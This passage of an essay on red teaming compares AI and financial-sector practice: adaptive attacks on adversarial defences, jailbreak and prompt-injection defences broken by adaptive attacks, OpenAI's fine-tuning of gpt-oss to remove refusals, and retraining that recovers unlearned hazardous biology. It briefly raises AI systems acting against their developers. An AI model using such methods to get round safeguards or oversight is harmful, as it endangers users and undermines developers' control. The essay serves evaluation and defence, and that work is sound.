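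The Microsoft paper also cites work that poses a problem for the existence-proof argument. That work, both theoretical and experimental, shows that if a language model has any chance at all of producing a given output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. In that case the developer knows that a jailbreak exists before the red team starts, so finding one doesn't refute anything a well-informed person believed. It is more useful to learn how hard the jailbreak was to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the practical goal of security is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it, and that jailbreaking most models was still cheap when they wrote. Microsoft repeatedly attacked and repaired its Phi-3 models to make them harder to break. A red team can support that work by recording the time and skill each successful attack took.

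### The system around the model

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* accepts that red teaming is a search for weaknesses but argues that AI testers search too narrowly. They concentrate on what the model can be made to say and neglect the software, people and organisation around it. The paper recommends that a group ask what it has done, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real conditions. It also proposes red teaming at two levels. The first examines the model, and the second follows the whole system through seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, starting with whether the problem needs AI at all.

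Microsoft's experience supports the complaint. In one operation, its testers examined a video-processing AI application and found an outdated component unrelated to AI. An attacker could have reached internal systems by uploading a specially made video file. Testers who only typed prompts into the model would have missed this. In another operation, the testers used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions, tricked the system into writing a script that called them, and ran the script to extract users' private data. Each step depended on how the model was connected to other software. These cases also show that at least one large developer was testing whole systems before the complaint appeared.

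The proposal to question everything from the first idea onwards has a drawback. Red-team findings are hard to dispute because somebody carried out the attack, but no attack could settle whether a hospital needs a chatbot. A design review might answer that question well, though its conclusions would rest on judgement and so be easier to dispute. The paper also recommends pairing red teaming with ordinary testing, and says that testers could structure and automate much of what is now called red teaming. That would free the red team to look for problems nobody has thought of yet.

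### When readers take a search for an assurance

This view assumes that people read a red-team report as a list of things that went wrong, but many readers want to know whether the system is safe. In an article summarising a December 2024 workshop on AI testing, CSET observes that when a developer promises to red-team a model for safety, people often take this as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards. The article adds to the confusion by describing red teaming as an attempt to measure security and then saying that current methods can't produce quantifiable results about risk.

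In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues asked whether red teaming had become "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. They examined six publicly reported exercises, on models including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. In all six exercises, the testers uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, a finding that strongly supports red teaming.

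None of the six exercises led a developer to withhold its model. The developers proposed or made repairs, but outsiders often could not tell whether the repairs had worked. Only three exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour. One developer released its full set of 38,961 attacks, but none disclosed the complete cost of its exercise.

The amount of effort also varied widely. Paid members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. In two of the cases, red teaming continued for six or seven months before release. A developer could truthfully write "we red-teamed the model" after either amount of work. Of the 104 research papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that almost everyone recognises, such as leaks of private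 data.

Feffer and colleagues feared that red teaming would turn into "approval-stamping", where a developer mentions that it took place but gives no details of what the testers found or what changed. Policymakers were encouraging this through the US executive order on AI at the time, which referred to red teaming eight times but did not specify which risks it should cover or who should carry it out. The researchers did not dismiss red teaming, but they argued that offering it as an answer to every safety concern comes close to theatre.

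The absence of any cancelled release is weaker evidence than it looks. A developer that shelved a model after a disastrous exercise might never publish the exercise, so a search of public reports would tend to miss it, and a developer that repairs a flaw may not need to cancel. The missing details are a more serious problem, because without them nobody outside the company can tell a good repair from a poor one.

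Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or do closely related work. Eleven described red teaming that began only after the software had been built, when a serious finding means expensive changes and a late launch. One tester recalled that by the fifth day his boss was hinting that the team should let the defenders win. Another described how his team got into weather prediction software through a back door and paused the sensors that supplied its data, a flaw that the defenders had no means of fixing. The attack proved that the weakness existed, but managers, who had earlier thought that the team's fake disaster reports might work as publicity, were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

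Some of the interviewees tested against lists. An outside expert who examined a government chatbot received four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. Testers can finish a list and report a pass, which suits an organisation that needs to satisfy a regulator. But this kind of test is effectively a benchmark, and it can't find a harm that is missing from the list.

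Ren and colleagues recruited people through social networks and personal referrals, and more than half of those interviewed had less than a year's experience of red teaming. Their 17 interviews show that such pressures occur, but not how common they are. Their study and the work of Feffer and colleagues are both about AI. Evidence about how company boards read reports on network intrusions is mostly anecdotal, like SpecterOps' story of the managers who disagreed about what their engagement had proved.

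People who hold that red teaming was never a measurement can't blame only the reader for misreading a report when the supplier knows that the reader is paying for reassurance. A red team can make misreading less likely by stating which belief it refuted, where it started and what help it had. Feffer and colleagues would add the areas of risk that the testers knowingly chose not to test.

### Three questions without an answer

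On this view, red teaming shows only one of the four things defenders want to know, which is whether there is a way in. It doesn't measure how much of what attackers do the defenders would catch, because the testers deliberately looked for the weakest points. Proving that a path works also doesn't show how likely a real attacker is to find and use it. The effort involved gives only a rough indication of that likelihood, since more attackers could manage a path that takes an afternoon than one that takes a skilled team five weeks.

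It is almost as hard to tell whether the organisation is safer than before. The insurer can ask the testers to repeat the password theft after the repair, and if the testers fail, the insurer has some evidence that the repair works against that attack. But every path the testers did not find is still open, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that repairs can introduce new risks.

The insurer has a limited budget and a list of real weaknesses. Proof that a weakness exists gives it no reason to fix a flaw that criminals exploit every week before one that only its own testers have noticed. To decide which to fix first, it needs to know something about the criminals.

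## The view that exercises should imitate known attackers

Supporters of threat-led testing argue that a red team should imitate the attackers that intelligence suggests are likely to target the insurer. Criminals differ in their habits and budgets. One gang may always begin by phoning the help desk, while another buys stolen passwords and moves on if they don't work. Supporters say that testers otherwise use their favourite techniques, and the insurer may spend its budget fixing weaknesses that no criminal would bother with.

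Supporters of this view can also reply to Atkinson. If most attackers use the same few of his 39,333 variants, a team that copies them can learn something about real attacks from a handful of tests. How much it learns depends on how good the intelligence about those attackers is.

### From intelligence report to joint replay

Financial regulators have developed this idea in the most detail. British regulators have used the CBEST scheme since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The European Central Bank (ECB) maintains a similar framework, TIBER-EU (threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming). The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for selected financial firms. The ECB oversees the DORA tests of the euro area's most important banks and uses TIBER-EU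 to run them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025).

Suppose the insurer's regulator requires such a test. The insurer and the regulator first agree which services matter most, such as paying claims. The insurer's control team then hires two sets of specialists, one to gather intelligence and one to attack. The European Commission lets one company supply both, but only if the company keeps their staff separate.

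The intelligence specialists study the insurer from the outside, as an attacker would, looking for exposed servers, leaked documents and staff who reveal too much online. They also work out which groups are likely to attack it and how those groups operate. The imitation is already imperfect at this stage because, as the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* acknowledges, real attackers may prepare for months and can break the law to learn about an internal network. To compensate, the insurer gives the specialists an overview of its systems and details of recent incidents.

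The next step is to write the scenarios. Each is a fictional attack with a named type of attacker, a goal and a series of steps, all modelled on real cases. For example, a ransomware gang might persuade the insurer's help desk to reset a password and then work towards the claims system. The Bank of England wants scenarios to focus on what is probable rather than on everything that is theoretically possible. The European Commission requires at least three scenarios with different attackers and methods, one of which may involve a threat that nobody has seen yet.

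The red team then attacks the insurer's live systems without the defenders' knowledge. CBEST requires the team's plan to show how each step relates to a scenario and to a service the regulator cares about. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a leg-up, as it did in the insurer's earlier exercise.

Afterwards the testers and defenders replay the attack together. In the EU they must also hold a purple-team exercise, where they can discuss other routes or try scenarios that the red team never finished. The ECB added this requirement to TIBER-EU to match DORA (*TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA*, 2025). The exercise partly answers Atkinson's objection, since the defenders can ask what would have happened if the testers had used a different method. CBEST testers also say what they think they could have achieved with more time and resources.

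| | CBEST | DORA tests |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | When the regulator asks, after some incidents, or at the firm's own request | At least every three years |
| Gathering intelligence | About 10 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Testing | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks of active attack |
| Afterwards | Review workshop and repair plan | Replay, purple teaming and repair plan |

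A whole CBEST project usually takes 9 to 12 months. Firms do not pass or fail. The firm writes a plan to fix what the testers found, and the regulator follows its progress for another 6 to 12 months or longer. The Bank of England also anticipates the sort of pressure that Ren and colleagues heard about in their interviews, and tells testers to report a firm that leaves its vulnerable systems out of the test, tips off its security staff or presses the testers for a favourable result.

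### What the British tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments of banks, insurers and other financial institutions. The testers most often imitated capable state groups, organised criminals and malicious insiders. Their scenarios typically involved a compromised supplier, a deceived employee or an insider abusing their access.

The Bank of England counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. ATT&CK has only 15 tactics, so the Bank must have counted each time one succeeded. It did not publish the number of failures, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

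Many of the weaknesses were ordinary. Testers found unpatched machines, weak passwords, and passwords that staff had saved in spreadsheets or on open file shares. Some help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Some firms had not properly separated the networks where they develop software from those that run the business.

A penetration test would probably find passwords in a spreadsheet for less money than an exercise based on an intelligence report about a foreign state. But it might also find hundreds of other flaws, and the firm would have little idea which ones led to anything important. In a CBEST assessment, the testers exploit a weakness while pursuing a goal that a real attacker might have, so the firm can see what that weakness could lead to.

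Capable attackers use ordinary weaknesses too. In the same publication, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre describes how Scattered Spider, a group of English-speaking criminals, persuaded help desks to reset passwords. Volt Typhoon, a highly capable group that has targeted critical infrastructure in the United States, relies on valid accounts to stay inside a network. The match between these cases and the test findings is weak evidence that red teams behave like real attackers, because testers who followed scenarios based on intelligence about real attacks were bound to exploit some of the same weaknesses. Showing that they do would take separate data on both groups.

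A scenario also leaves testers plenty of room to follow their own habits. It may call for stealing a password, but the testers still choose the tool. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change testing companies between assessments, partly to get more varied methods. This is sensible, though changing companies would matter less if every team could reproduce a given attacker faithfully.

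### Named groups and a fixed level of threat

MITRE, which maintains ATT&CK, imitates attackers to evaluate security products. It chooses one or more named groups for each round, reconstructs their methods mainly from public reports, and runs the same attack against every participating product in a laboratory. The first round, in 2018, imitated APT3. The 2025 round imitated Scattered Spider and the Chinese espionage group Mustang Panda. MITRE publishes what each product detected at each step but doesn't name a winner, so several vendors can claim to have won the same round.

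Every product faces the same attack, so customers can compare results in a way they can't with reports from two different red teams. But vendors know in advance which groups MITRE will imitate and can prepare for them, so Atkinson's narrow and broad rules could earn the same score. A perfect score may mean that a product recognises a wide range of attacks, or that its makers carefully studied one group's past operations.

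Three of the largest vendors, Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they wanted to concentrate on developing their products and serving customers. Outsiders can infer little about the quality of the tests from these withdrawals, because a vendor with good results from earlier rounds has more to lose than to gain from another. But the results are less useful to a customer choosing between one of those three and a competitor.

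The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines an attacker by capability, without naming a particular one. Its "design basis threat" describes the force that a nuclear plant's owner must be able to defend against. The public part of the rule describes trained attackers who are willing to die, may have an accomplice inside the plant, and may bring automatic weapons, explosives and a vehicle bomb. The commission keeps more specific details secret. In 2005, Congress ordered it to evaluate security at each plant at least once every three years, partly through mock attacks. In these, a mock attack force carrying laser weapons tries to reach the equipment that keeps the reactor safe. The guards know the exercise is coming, unlike a bank's security staff in a CBEST assessment.

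This approach suits an industry with very few real attacks to learn from. It also makes the result easier to interpret, because the regulator has said beforehand how strong an attacker the plant has to withstand. But the choice of that level depends on more than intelligence about attackers. The commission does not require owners to defend their plants against an enemy state. In 2006, Congress's auditors criticised the commission because its staff had dropped some weapons from a draft of the threat after the industry objected. The auditors said this made the commission appear to base the threat on what owners could reasonably defend against, when it should have based it on what terrorists might do.

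### The attackers that AI researchers assume

Bank regulators worry that testers will imitate the wrong criminals, and critics of AI security research say that many researchers have not based their attacks on those of real criminals at all. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers had concentrated on sophisticated mathematical attacks while real attackers got by with simple ones.

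The title refers to a common way of fooling a machine-learning model. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, give its simplest form:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original input, such as the data describing a connection to a network, and J measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, gives the direction to change each part of the input to make the answer worse. The attacker shifts every part by a small amount, ε, in that direction. The result, x′, may look almost the same as x but get a different answer. To calculate the gradient exactly, the attacker needs access to the model's internal workings.

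Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case in which an attacker had done this. They also obtained data from a security company that uses machine learning to detect phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the company's detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. When the researchers examined a small number of the others, they found decades-old tricks. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI, describes what appears to be the same case and lists 23 blurred logos and 20 cropped ones. Blurring and cropping got the pages past the part of the system that compares logos, but other parts still identified them.

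The sample consists of pages that the detector could not classify confidently, so it would miss any attack good enough to be confidently classified as harmless. The researchers were careful not to claim too much, and ended their presentation of the paper by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

The second case was Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers, some of them without machine learning. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many messages. Spammers don't get immediate feedback, so they can't easily tell which change helped. An academic attack on a single model may therefore be weak evidence of whether a spammer could get a message through.

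The third case was a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so a criminal short of time might well prefer the third-placed team's method. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from leading security conferences. Only three gave an attack's cost in money, and none counted the human effort.

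They conclude that attackers choose the easiest method that works. This is a good reason to test easy methods first, but a weaker reason to ignore difficult ones, because difficult methods can become easier. Sinha and colleagues point out that AI makes cyberattacks easier to carry out. If software can write a sophisticated attack in a few minutes, a criminal no longer needs to understand the mathematics behind it.

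### How much access attackers really have

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could see or change in their systems, and compared the answers with what published attacks require. All six kinds of attack they considered were possible against some of the systems, but researchers often assumed more access than attackers would have.

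For example, some attacks tamper with the data a model learns from. Of 16 papers on one type of tampering, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the data. A survey used the share of data from public sources as a guide to how much an outsider could alter. At most about 11% of respondents reported a share in that range, and many more used either no public data or a great deal of it.

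Access to finished models also varied. An attacker who can't see inside a model can still send it inputs and study the answers. Eight of 11 published methods for fooling a model this way needed between 100 and 1,000 inputs. Only 5% of respondents set a limit in that range, while about 16% allowed fewer than 100 inputs and another 16% set no limit.

This mismatch is less serious than it sounds because a method that needs 500 inputs also works outside the 100-to-1,000 range, on systems with a higher limit or none, which together made up about 24% of the sample. The result for attacks that require full knowledge of the model is more damaging. Only about 4% of respondents gave outsiders both the model and the ability to submit inputs, compared with 35% who allowed inputs but kept the model private.

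A red team can use the survey to rule out some attackers, but not to learn which of the remaining methods real attackers prefer. Grosse and colleagues also recruited respondents through social media and personal contacts. The figures above cover access by outsiders, and an employee could do much more.

Later researchers have mostly accepted the criticism but kept using the attacks. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), elShehaby and Matrawy agree that an outsider would be very unlikely to obtain the gradients of a system that watches a company's internal network. They still tested about 2,200 versions of such a system against gradient attacks, reasoning that a design that withstands an unrealistically well-informed attacker should also withstand a realistic one.

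*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) offers another defence, that an attacker who doesn't compute gradients could try changes at random and keep the ones that work. This search would be less efficient, since the gradient shows where to look, but it might reach the same result. On this view, a gradient attack is a quick way for testers to find weaknesses that a patient attacker could find by trial and error. The argument is reasonable where attackers get many attempts and clear feedback, but it is weak for a system like Facebook's, which is designed to deny them both.

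### Bringing the discipline to AI red teams

Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to follow the practice of red teams in computer security. They recommend that a team write down exactly which attacker it is imitating and stick to that description. The team should base the description on intelligence and on records of how people use the system, update it often, and concentrate on weaknesses that are serious and likely to attract attackers. They would still allow speculative attackers, especially in research on new methods, as long as the assumptions are realistic.

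Imitating known attackers should in one respect be easier for an AI company than for a bank. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can record what users type, including failed attempts to get round its safeguards, while a bank may never learn about a criminal who studied its website and decided to go elsewhere. The AI company loses this advantage if it publishes a model for anyone to download, because it then has no record of what people try. Attackers can also compute the model's gradients without restriction.

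Intelligence about known attackers also helps little with some of the dangers that AI red teams study. Developers want to know whether a model might help somebody build a biological weapon, and they can't wait for a series of cases to learn how such people operate. They also test whether an AI system might itself act against its developers' intentions. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating such a system as something like a disloyal employee. The comparison gives testers a place to start, but it rests on an assumption about how the system would behave, and nobody has a record of that behavior like the one that exists for Scattered Spider.

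### When attackers change their habits

Even good records describe only what attackers did in the past. Under the CBEST timetable, the project ends about four months after the intelligence work does, and repairs can take another six to twelve months. The insurer may therefore finish its repairs 10 to 16 months after the specialists described the attackers. Under DORA, it may then wait until the third year for its next test.

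Some of what the specialists described will still be true. Criminals have tricked employees and stolen passwords for decades, and a help desk that learns to check callers' identities will benefit no matter which gang calls. Gangs change details such as their tools much faster. A test that reproduces a gang's general approach should therefore stay useful for longer than one that reproduces its exact commands.

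Attackers also change their methods in response to defenders. Suppose the insurer's new rule catches 90% of password thieves because most of them use the simplest procedure. Thieves who keep failing have a reason to switch to a procedure that the rule misses. If they all switch, the rule will catch none of them, but an exercise based on last year's intelligence will still show a 90% catch rate.

This case is extreme, because some thieves don't know another procedure and others will rob somebody else instead. The insurer gains something whenever an attack becomes more expensive, and Apruzzese and colleagues regard raising the attacker's costs as the whole purpose of a defence. But the better a defence fits attackers' current habits, the more reason they have to change them. The Bank of England itself notes that attackers skip steps, repeat them and adapt as they go. Its testers can adapt too,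 but they have to keep to the spirit of a scenario that the regulator has reviewed.

### Attackers missing from the record

Intelligence is also biased in a way that better scheduling won't fix, because specialists can only describe attackers whom somebody noticed. For example, a clumsy gang might break into 90 companies in a year and a skilled gang into 10. If the victims notice 80% of the clumsy gang's intrusions but only 10% of the skilled gang's, the record will contain 72 intrusions by the clumsy gang and one by the skilled gang. The skilled gang would then account for 10% of the intrusions but just over 1% of the record.

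The methods on record are biased in the same way, because defenders notice intrusions that use methods they can detect. A red team that copies those intrusions will tend to use methods that somebody's defences have already caught, so its attacks may fail more often than those of the attackers it is supposed to represent. Investigators can correct for some of this bias, since they often discover an intrusion months later and reconstruct the steps that nobody saw at the time, but they can't do this for intrusions that are never discovered.

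The European rule that allows one forward-looking scenario partly solves this problem by letting the insurer test against an attacker who appears in no report. The other scenarios (at least two) must still come from intelligence. This division makes sense for a firm that loses money mainly to common criminals, but it is harder to justify where a single successful attack could be catastrophic, because the few groups capable of one also leave the least evidence of how they work. In those cases, some specialists would test against an attacker stronger than any they expect instead of trying to predict the attacker.

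## The view that exercises should use a stronger attacker than any expected

An insurer that can't predict its attackers can test its defenses against a stronger attacker than any it expects. Suppose it gives its testers the clerk's laptop again, but adds the network plans and the text of every detection rule, and allows six months instead of six weeks. If they still can't reach the claims database, a gang without this help should fail too, whatever methods it prefers.

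The case for this view is a dominance argument, which holds that a tester at least as strong as every real attacker can stand in for all of them. Engineers reason similarly when they design a building to bear several times the load they expect, and Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) apply the principle to AI models in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write that a test against an attacker who knows everything about a model "implies robustness to black-box adversaries, but not the other way around". Black-box adversaries can't see inside the model.

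Carlini and colleagues also appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from 1883 that a defence should hold even if the enemy knows how it works. Defenders may keep a small secret, such as a password, if they can easily replace it and outsiders can't work it out. By this standard the insurer can withhold its passwords from the testers, but it shouldn't rely on a detection product that stops working once an attacker has read its rules.

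The argument needs three premises:

1. The tester is at least as strong as any real attacker in every respect that affects the result.
2. The tester tries as hard as possible to succeed.
3. The tester and the real attackers face the same system.

Effort is on the list because a well-equipped tester can still overlook an attack. Carlini and colleagues show why with a formula for a model's worst-case error:

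E[ max J(x′) ], over every x′ within a distance ε of x

As before, J measures how wrong the model's answer is. The maximum is taken over every altered input x′ that the attacker may use, and E is the average over ordinary inputs x. Testers can rarely calculate the maximum, so they use the worst x′ they found. Their figure can't exceed the true maximum and may be far below it.

The conclusion also follows only if the testers fail. If they reach the database after six months with the rule book, the insurer hasn't learned whether a gang could do the same.

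### How machine-learning security came to demand adaptive attacks

Machine learning researchers learned how much an attacker's effort matters through a long series of failures. They have known since about 2013 that tiny changes to an image can make a model misclassify it, and many have proposed defences. At first they usually tested a new defence against existing attacks. This is a weak test, because the people who designed those attacks had never seen the defence.

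Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven worked largely by spoiling the gradient, which attackers use to decide how to change an image. Images that fooled the model still existed, but the usual attacks could no longer find them. Athalye and his co-authors found other ways to estimate a useful gradient, and defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially.

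The old and new results sometimes differed greatly. The developers of one defence had reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack cut this to 30%, well below the 47% that the same training method achieves without the added defence. Another team had dismissed a stronger attack on its defence as computationally impossible. When Athalye and his co-authors ran such an attack, accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

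They could not weaken the claims made for the other two defences, which both train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. They also left out two defences with mathematical proofs. Their result therefore shows that most of the tests in this group were poor, but not whether a good defence is possible.

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that someone designs after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. If the developers change the defence, the attacker may adapt again. They also reject artificial limits on computing power, since making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

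They offer a way to spot a tester who is weaker than he seems. An attacker with full access can always ignore the extra information, so if he does worse than an attacker without it, he is using his access badly. The insurer could apply the same check. If testers who have read the detection rules set off more alarms than last year's team did without them, the insurer should doubt the testers before it credits the rules.

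Researchers took the advice, at least formally. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 recent defences and got past them all, using only techniques that other researchers had already published. Many of the developers had tested their own defence by reusing an attack adapted to an earlier one. No single strategy would have defeated all 13, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

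The same thing happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and against hidden instructions in the material a model reads. Most of these defences had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle of proposed and broken defences. Some defences come with a proof that no sufficiently small change to an image can alter the model's answer, so defenders don't have to trust that the tester tried hard enough. But the proof typically covers only changes smaller than those a person would fail to notice, and the method takes a great deal of computing.

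### OpenAI plays the attacker

Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the numbers that make it up. A determined attacker can train away the model's refusals, so testing how well it refuses harmful requests is a poor measure of what that attacker could do. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, a team at the company therefore tried to make the most dangerous version of it that they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, played an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They excluded attackers able to build a comparable model from scratch, who would have little need of gpt-oss.

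The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. They compared both versions with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

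The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. The two were about equal on a set of outside biology tests. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3 at hacking, and none of the models could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level even after retraining with what the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls its "field-leading training stack". Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing the model would add little risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and their findings contributed to the decision to release it.

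This design is a good example of the dominance argument. The team retrained the model using the best methods of one of the world's leading AI companies, which few terrorists could match, rather than trying to guess how a terrorist would do it.

The premises hold only partly, though, as Wallace and colleagues mostly acknowledge. Their training dataset was fairly small and their tools were simple. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data, and the team did not test what would happen if an attacker put it back. They also tested a nearly finished version of the model, with similar capabilities, rather than the released one.

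METR (2025), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it adopted nine. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, so METR could not ask for a much longer attempt. METR also notes that better-resourced actors were out of scope, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and releases it publicly. OpenAI told METR that it had set its thresholds for High biological and chemical capability in advance, but did not say what they were. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to an unpublished draft.

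OpenAI also can't recall a model that people have downloaded, whereas the insurer can repeat its test next year and change its defences. Anyone who keeps a copy of the model can retrain it in 2030 with methods that nobody had in 2025. The test used a stronger attacker than most at the time, but the model may later face stronger ones.

### When the expected attacker is a state

OpenAI could reasonably expect to outmatch most people who would misuse its model. It is much harder for an AI company to test whether a foreign intelligence service could steal its unpublished models, because the company can't hire anyone stronger than that service.

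Gekker, Steratore and colleagues discuss this problem in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026. They come from the security company Irregular, the research institute RAND and several other organisations. They rank attackers by operational capacity (OC). OC3 covers persistent non-state attackers, OC4 covers leading institutions with cyber capabilities, and OC5 covers states with very large resources. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out these classes in the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They describe an OC5 operation as roughly what 1,000 experts could do with skills years ahead of public knowledge, state backing, and years to spend up to $1 billion on one target. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, also uses five attacker levels and matches a security level to each.

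According to the agenda, companies can generally buy red-team exercises that represent OC3 and some OC4 attackers, though often at a high price. But "no commercial service can fully simulate" an OC5 attacker. An AI company that passes the best commercial exercise has therefore learned little about how it would fare against an OC5 attacker, the kind it has most reason to fear.

Gekker and colleagues propose detailed specifications for the strongest exercises. The company would give the testers what a state could be expected to obtain, such as an employee's login, access to the building, and knowledge of how the systems work. It would also give them the network access an attacker could gain through a software flaw that nobody else has discovered. The specification would set the number of person-years of elite expertise required, so that a company couldn't claim to meet the standard after hiring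 two people for a fortnight. It would also set deadlines for repairs, for example two weeks for urgent flaws and four for the next most serious, and require the testers to attack again afterwards. They also suggest that governments run some exercises themselves, using their own intelligence about attackers.

Retesting helps satisfy the premise that testers and attackers face the same system. When the company repairs the flaws, it changes the system that the testers attacked, and a repair may open a new path for attackers.

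Some of the agenda's authors stand to gain from its proposals. Two of them founded and own shares in Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI companies and governments. One of the two, Dan Lahav, also co-wrote the RAND report that the classes are based on. The agenda discloses that its recommendations, including the red-team specifications, could enlarge Irregular's market, and that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings. RAND had independent reviewers check the work, and they were shown this disclosure. The workshop had 14 participants, and the specifications came second for cost-effectiveness but were not among the ten most important priorities. The admission that nobody can sell a full OC5 test is more credible coming from a company that sells red-teaming, but the proposed remedy deserves more caution because it would mean longer and more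 expensive exercises.

### Testers who are weaker than they think

A defence may survive a test because it is good or because the tester made a mistake, and the results can look the same either way. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes an extreme case. A paper accepted at a top security conference reported that attacks on a defence called SABRE succeeded only 11% of the time on one set of images. Carlini found an error in the test code, and after he changed one line, the model got every attacked image wrong. SABRE's developers then released three revised versions, and Carlini defeated each with another small change.

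Their paper had reported that the model was more accurate on one task under attack than without an attack, which was a warning sign that the attack might not be working.

People who test their own defence have an obvious reason to stop early. Carlini and colleagues advise them to change their frame of mind completely once the defence is finished and try as hard as they can to show that it doesn't work. An outside red team has less of a stake in the defence, but it may also stop early because it has a fixed budget or a client who wants good news.

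A well-intentioned developer with plenty of computing power may still miss attacks that work. In part of the study by Nasr and colleagues, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants in a public contest together succeeded in all of them. The contest had more than 500 participants, so this doesn't show that a typical person does better than the software. But a developer who had run only the software would have counted almost a third of those cases as safe. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

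What defenders can learn from a supposedly superior tester's failed attack therefore depends on the record of what the tester tried. If the insurer's team spent five of its six months on one approach, its extra time added much less to the test than the length of the contract suggests.

### Access in place of skill

Supporters reasonably reply that defenders can make up for a tester's missing skill by granting access. A state might need a year to recruit one of the insurer's employees or find an unknown flaw in its software, but the insurer can give testers an equivalent login in an afternoon, so they start from the point the state would have reached.

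Che and colleagues provide some evidence that this works for AI models. They took a small open-weight model from Meta and used eight methods to make it forget hazardous biology, which gave them 65 versions to attack. Some of their attacks changed only the text the model received, while others changed the model itself, for instance by retraining it briefly on no more than 128 examples. For 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of retraining recovered at least as much of the forgotten knowledge as the best of five text attacks.

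They then used text attacks from the UK AI Security Institute that the people building the defences had not seen. Retraining did at least as well as these attacks on 60 of the 65 versions tested. So a tester who can retrain a model may get a cautious estimate of what a cleverer attacker could achieve with text alone. But the estimate was too low for the other five versions, and all 65 came from one model that is far smaller than the models people worry about most.

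Access can also make the test so hard that defenders learn very little from failing it. The original model scored 70% on a test of hazardous biology. After the most successful of the eight methods, it scored 26%. The best text attack raised this to 28%, and retraining raised it to 66%. The 66% figure is the relevant one for a company that publishes the model. If the company instead keeps the model on its own computers, where customers can only send it text, 28% is probably much closer to what those customers could achieve, unless someone steals the model.

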